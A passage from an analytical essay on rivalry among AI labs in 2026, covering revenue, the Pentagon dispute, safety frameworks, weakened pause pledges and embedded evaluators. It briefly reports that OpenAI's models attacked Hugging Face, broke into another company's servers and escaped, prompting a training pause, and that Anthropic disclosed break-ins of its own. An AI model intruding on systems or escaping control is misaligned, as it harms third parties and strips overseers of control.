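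Anthropic benefited more from distribution than its size would suggest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to businesses that already buy their cloud services, while OpenAI's contract with Microsoft long kept its main models off Amazon's and Google's marketplaces. A company that wanted a capable model from its existing supplier might therefore have chosen Claude without considering Anthropic's culture.

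Google also gains when Anthropic does. It owns a stake in Anthropic, sells it computing power, and takes a fee on its sales through Google's marketplace. Google's managers may still want Gemini to win, but losing a customer to Claude costs Google less than losing one to ChatGPT.

### OpenAI and Google catch up

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credits demand for newer models and business products. None of these requires a happier or more united company. In the same quarter, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff and its models attacked Hugging Face. If internal conflict had caused OpenAI's decline, as Thompson argued, we might have expected the decline to continue.

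Some of the recovery may be expensive to maintain. At the end of September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which in OpenAI's own tests matched GPT-6 Astra on a difficult coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. Better engineering may explain part of that saving, but OpenAI also lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue and was already subsidising heavy users. According to an estimate in Stratechery, a $200 subscription bought up to $14,000 worth of Codex use, compared with $8,000 worth of Claude. A lab can keep prices that low only while investors cover its losses.

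Google's results are harder to explain by culture. The company lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper in June, but that autumn it released four models in seven weeks. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking on October 28, though only selected users could try it. By November 18 Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third, but as a coding agent it performed about as well as Anthropic's best at roughly half the cost per task.

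Google's progress shows that a lab can reach the front while its staff complain to journalists, perhaps because it has its own chips, a great deal of money and several thousand other researchers. It doesn't prove that losing senior researchers is harmless. A frontier model takes many months to develop, so people who left in June may have done much of the work on Gemini 4. Google's next generation of models will be a better test of whether the departures hurt.

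Hobart offers a reason to expect close competition. Cloud computing needs enormous investment and supports three companies with large market shares. AI needs even more investment, so it may also support several large companies doing roughly the same thing. In such a market, culture might help decide which lab is ahead in a given year without giving any of them a lasting lead.

### The Pentagon dispute

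The most famous example of Anthropic's principles costing it business is its dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, which its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* lists as mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

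In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said ruled out the same two uses. The two labs' stated limits were therefore closer than the headlines suggested, though Anthropic was more willing to fight publicly over them.

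The courts have not settled the matter. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The lost $200 million contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covers only work done directly under the department's contracts, so the vast majority of customers are unaffected. He had an obvious reason to reassure them, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

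The indirect costs could be larger. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and it now intends to use several suppliers. In its share filing, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list almost every possible risk in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that customers have done either.

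### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic's other safety decisions, such as delaying Mythos, have probably cost it more than the Pentagon contract, but few of those costs have been published. Mowshowitz attributes a weak third quarter partly to Fable's data-retention rule, several Claude models that people disliked, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Fable's suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent, so if the suspension hurt sales, other products more than made up for it.

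Strictly enforcing its rules would cost Anthropic most of the revenue it earns from customers who break them. Anthropic disclosed that customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That was between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, or about ten times the value of the Pentagon contract. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Later filings could show whether the share falls.

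Some evidence suggests that customers tolerate Anthropic's caution. Axios found that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite complaints about costs and restrictions. Nearly 2,000 customers each pay at least $1 million a year. But a company might pay for Claude because it writes good code, and regard the safety policies as a nuisance.

Customer surveys don't separate these motives, and investors in the labs paid for some of the best-known ones. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders and put Anthropic first in business use of language models, with 32 per cent to OpenAI's 25 per cent. The same year Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology executives and put OpenAI first. The two firms asked different people different questions, so both may have reported their results honestly. Menlo also found that buyers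 switched models mainly for better performance. Neither survey asked buyers to choose between equally good models from labs with different safety records, which would be the most direct test.

The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether a safety reputation wins customers. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's servers, but its business revenue still doubled that quarter. Customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers. They may not have cared, or they may have seen nowhere safer to go, since Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins nine days later. Some were also tied to contracts or needed more time to change suppliers. If a safety reputation does win customers, its effect was too weak that summer to outweigh better models and lower prices.

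Thompson argues that Anthropic's safety mission attracts talented researchers, who build better models, and that customers pay for those models whether or not they value safety. This is more plausible than the idea that companies choose Claude because they admire Anthropic's principles. It also means that Anthropic could lose customers quickly if its models fell behind, even if its safety record improved.

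Anthropic's plans suggest that it doesn't expect to win through reputation alone. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. If so, its position depends on a technical race in which OpenAI and Google are also strong, and its culture matters mainly for how well it competes.

### Did anyone predict the order?

None of the commentators above predicted in 2023, from the labs' cultures, that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in revenue. Such a prediction would have been impressive. Hobart was slow to take Anthropic seriously. Thompson and 海外独角兽 published their explanations in June 2026, when Anthropic was already ahead. SignalFire praised Anthropic's culture in May 2025 to explain why people stayed, but did not forecast sales.

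The 2021 document on coding is an early prediction, but about a market rather than a culture. Dario Amodei didn't claim certainty. In 2024, according to 海外独角兽's paraphrase, he said he had seen several industry consensuses collapse overnight and had learned to concentrate on his own bets. He thought being right even half the time would be valuable.

Olson came closest to predicting commercial success from culture. She argued that a mission-obsessed culture was a commercial advantage when OpenAI still had more revenue, and her argument looked stronger a few months later. But by the time her column appeared, Claude Code had already taken off and Anthropic's new legal product had apparently set off a $300 billion fall in software and financial shares, so she was explaining a success that investors could already see.

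Descriptions of the labs have changed with their fortunes. After ChatGPT, OpenAI's habit of trying many things and releasing them quickly looked like the reason it was winning, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude looked like a serious mistake. By June 2026, 海外独角兽 was presenting Anthropic's restraint as discipline and OpenAI's many projects as a failure to say no, though OpenAI's willingness to try many things had been much the same when people admired it. Five months later, The Straits Times was crediting OpenAI with greater focus. That last change reflected more than the company's fortunes, because OpenAI had dropped some projects.

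Axios wrote that Anthropic's caution and refusal to bend established its lead and also left it isolated. That may be true, but we can't use an explanation that fits success and failure equally well to predict which will come next. A useful forecast would have to specify the trait, the measure and the date. For example, someone who thinks shared belief is decisive could predict that Anthropic will still earn more than OpenAI at the end of 2027, now that both companies are concentrating on coding.

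## Have the labs grown more alike?

Anthropic's founders wanted to change how other companies build AI, and the labs have grown more alike since 2023. They publish similar safety documents, and OpenAI has promised outside evaluators much the same access as Anthropic has. Safety practices that are easy to adopt have spread from lab to lab, but almost all the leading labs have added conditions that weaken their most demanding promise, which is to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

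### Two predictions

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the race to the top. A careful lab publishes its safety methods, which other companies can copy. Its reputation also attracts recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

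Amodei has an obvious interest in this theory, and only the rivals know what changed their policies. But if the theory is right, rivals should adopt a practice after Anthropic does, even when no law or accident forces them to, and outsiders can check whether that happens.

The opposite prediction is that competition makes the careful lab behave more like the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having a few lightly regulated companies race for customers and investors is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He also points out that Anthropic was winning this race when Amodei called for a slowdown, which could help the company stay ahead.

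Amodei accepts that commercial pressure is real, and that a leading lab both influences the field and speeds it up. He says he wants Anthropic's existence to lower the overall risk from AI. Whether it does is hard to test, because the safety gains have to outweigh the risk added by faster progress, and nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

### Frameworks and system cards

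Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and wanted its approach to be "exportable". OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order is consistent with a race to the top, but governments were also pressing labs to set out their safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs for theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before another summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft.

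The Future of Life Institute links the more recent, fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. Anthropic probably supplied the template, and governments got the slower companies to use it.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's card for Claude 2. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, mostly at Google, had proposed the similar "model card" in 2018. A good practice can therefore spread from a lab without a special reputation for caution.

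### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

OpenAI was also late to safety cases. Anthropic drew on the method in its 2024 policy, and Google DeepMind required safety cases for some models from February 2025. When OpenAI published its own guidelines in September 2026, it called safety cases "an aspirational north star", credited other safety-critical industries, and took aviation and nuclear power as its standard of rigour. The guidelines came less than three months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and during a training pause that followed another escape. These incidents are a more likely reason for the guidelines than a wish to match its rivals.

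The best evidence for Amodei's theory is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading lab accept them, and committed Anthropic to doing so alone if necessary. *Dario Is Right*, a newsletter that supports Amodei, reports that within hours Altman called it a great idea and wrote, "we will do the same" (Grech, 2026). No law required either lab to do this, and within days President Trump rejected the wider call for a slowdown.

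OpenAI also acted on Altman's promise. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four participants: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR had already been investigating the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was used to having evaluators around. A White House accord had by then recommended similar steps, which gave OpenAI another reason to go ahead, but Altman had publicly credited Amodei with the idea before the accord existed.

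In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI took the lead on capability limits. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't set a first limit or provide for an inspector or a penalty.

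OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is e to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

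Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Labs could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover. These are good reasons not to use loss alone, though Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested combining it with other measurements.

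Anthropic, then, followed OpenAI on sharing this data. The September escape seems to have contributed to OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI says its pause that month came "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules. A company that has just put itself at a disadvantage by pausing has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pause too.

### Weaker promises to pause

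The labs' own frameworks show how the promises to pause have changed.

| | Earlier promise | Later version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | February 2026: delays only in situations that depend on its competitors | If one lab pauses alone, the least careful labs set the pace |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival's release would already have changed the risks |
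| Google DeepMind | 2024: put work on hold or take other protective steps if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: may adopt some safeguards only if other labs do | Some safeguards achieve little unless every lab uses them |

The Future of Life Institute adds Meta, which in 2025 had promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns on AI risk, but the frameworks support its complaint. The institute also describes a similar change on military work, which all four companies used to ban and now seek.

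Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if a careful lab paused while others went ahead, the lab would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. Whether this is right depends on how rivals would react. If three labs each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If one lab stops and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 4 per cent. For the pause to make things worse, it would have to raise each remaining lab's risk above about 3 per cent. That could happen if the careful lab had been restraining the others, but Anthropic would need to show that it had that much influence. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

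The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

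The first commitment may never matter, because OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within eight days in November 2026, and CA23 expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead. The second commitment depends on competitors, which Anthropic can't control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

The February version did add one useful check. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve its risk report, which they don't have to do for other reports.

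Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who is married to Daniela Amodei, defends the new version in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He says the company always kept the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, although readers could easily think the commitments were unconditional. If he is right, Anthropic's earlier promise was less firm than its reputation suggested, and the company probably benefited from the misunderstanding.

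GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added their conditions about a year earlier. Anthropic therefore moved towards its rivals, as the second prediction implies, though its older exception makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

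A lab's written promises don't fully predict what it will do. In July the institute complained that no company would commit to pausing first. OpenAI then unilaterally paused training twice, after its own failures.

### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

In October 2026 a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and many of the company's usual allies disliked it. One critic was Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. Encode AI's president is one of the institute's reviewers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied to Calvin on October 21 by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Mowshowitz summarises the decisions alongside Calvin's nine criticisms.

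| Amodei's example | Likely cost | Possible other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost sales, and rivals use them as a selling point | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Holding Mythos back from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Too little computing power to serve everyone |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Goodwill in Washington |
| The Pentagon dispute | A contract worth up to $200 million, and some reputation | Keeping staff and attracting recruits |
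| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk | The law binds rivals too |
| Supporting export controls | Friction with chip makers | Slowing Chinese competitors |
| Detailed safety reports | Staff time and some embarrassment | The law now requires part of this |
| An essay on AI policy | Little money | Publicity |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $50 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion | Reputation before the listing |

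Amodei acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the decisions was a "nefarious scheme", but believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The biological safeguards are the strongest evidence of sincerity, because they annoy paying customers every day without benefiting most of them. Holding back Mythos may have been a bigger sacrifice, but Anthropic's motive for it is less clear. The gift of stock is worth the most money, but it doesn't slow the company down or make any model safer.

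Calvin's first four points were Anthropic's chip design team, computing deals worth $500 billion, Claude's leading role in 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and the company's heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his September appeal for a slowdown. That is mostly fair, because his strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, so the company would do these things whether it was sincere or cynical. The spending on faster research is harder to dismiss now that he wants the industry to slow down.

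Amodei defended Anthropic's new scaling policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework", as necessary for flexibility. Calvin objects that the framework contains no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, and Anthropic handles that law's requirements in the compliance framework, separately from its voluntary scaling policy. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has given California less to enforce under a law that the company helped to pass.

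Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have better handled its letter to Congress about the break-ins, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill. He has since contradicted the remark, writing in November that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. The bill matters more, because it would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

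*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) makes a more demanding criticism. It argues that a company that builds superintelligence because it expects to do so more safely than others also has a duty to do everything it can to change the conditions that make the race dangerous. Amodei's calls for legislation are a partial answer, but a bill that blocked stronger state laws could make those conditions worse.

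### Five thousand employees and a stock listing

Anthropic had about 2,000 employees at the start of 2026 and more than 5,000 by its listing in November, so at least three-fifths had probably been there for less than a year. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

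The five former employees' account is plausible, though they are too few to represent a staff of five thousand and may be more critical than those who stayed. The company was small and had no product in 2021, but by 2026 it was famous and its shares were valuable, so later recruits may have joined for different reasons.

On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors by themselves. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson restated the theory but did not address the complaint about growth.

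Outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic, so any pressure from the stock market may come mainly through its staff. Thousands of them own shares and can now see every day how investors judge the company's decisions. An employee who wants to delay a launch may have to persuade colleagues whose savings depend on it.

### Decisions to watch

A good test of Anthropic's culture would be a decision that costs it money but not its rivals. If it pulls clearly ahead with a highly capable model, its policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic itself would judge whether it had such a lead, so outsiders should check its risk reports for the evidence behind that judgement. If Anthropic instead justifies a risky model by pointing to its rivals, the board and the Trust could send the report back.

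Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic should keep publishing these figures using the same definitions, even when they look bad. It should also let outsiders check the figures on computing power, since it dropped a related question from METR's study.

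The clearest test may come from Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. If OpenAI and Google don't do the same and Congress passes nothing, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping these limits and matching its competitors' pace. If it drops the limits and blames its competitors, it will repeat the decision it made in February 2026.
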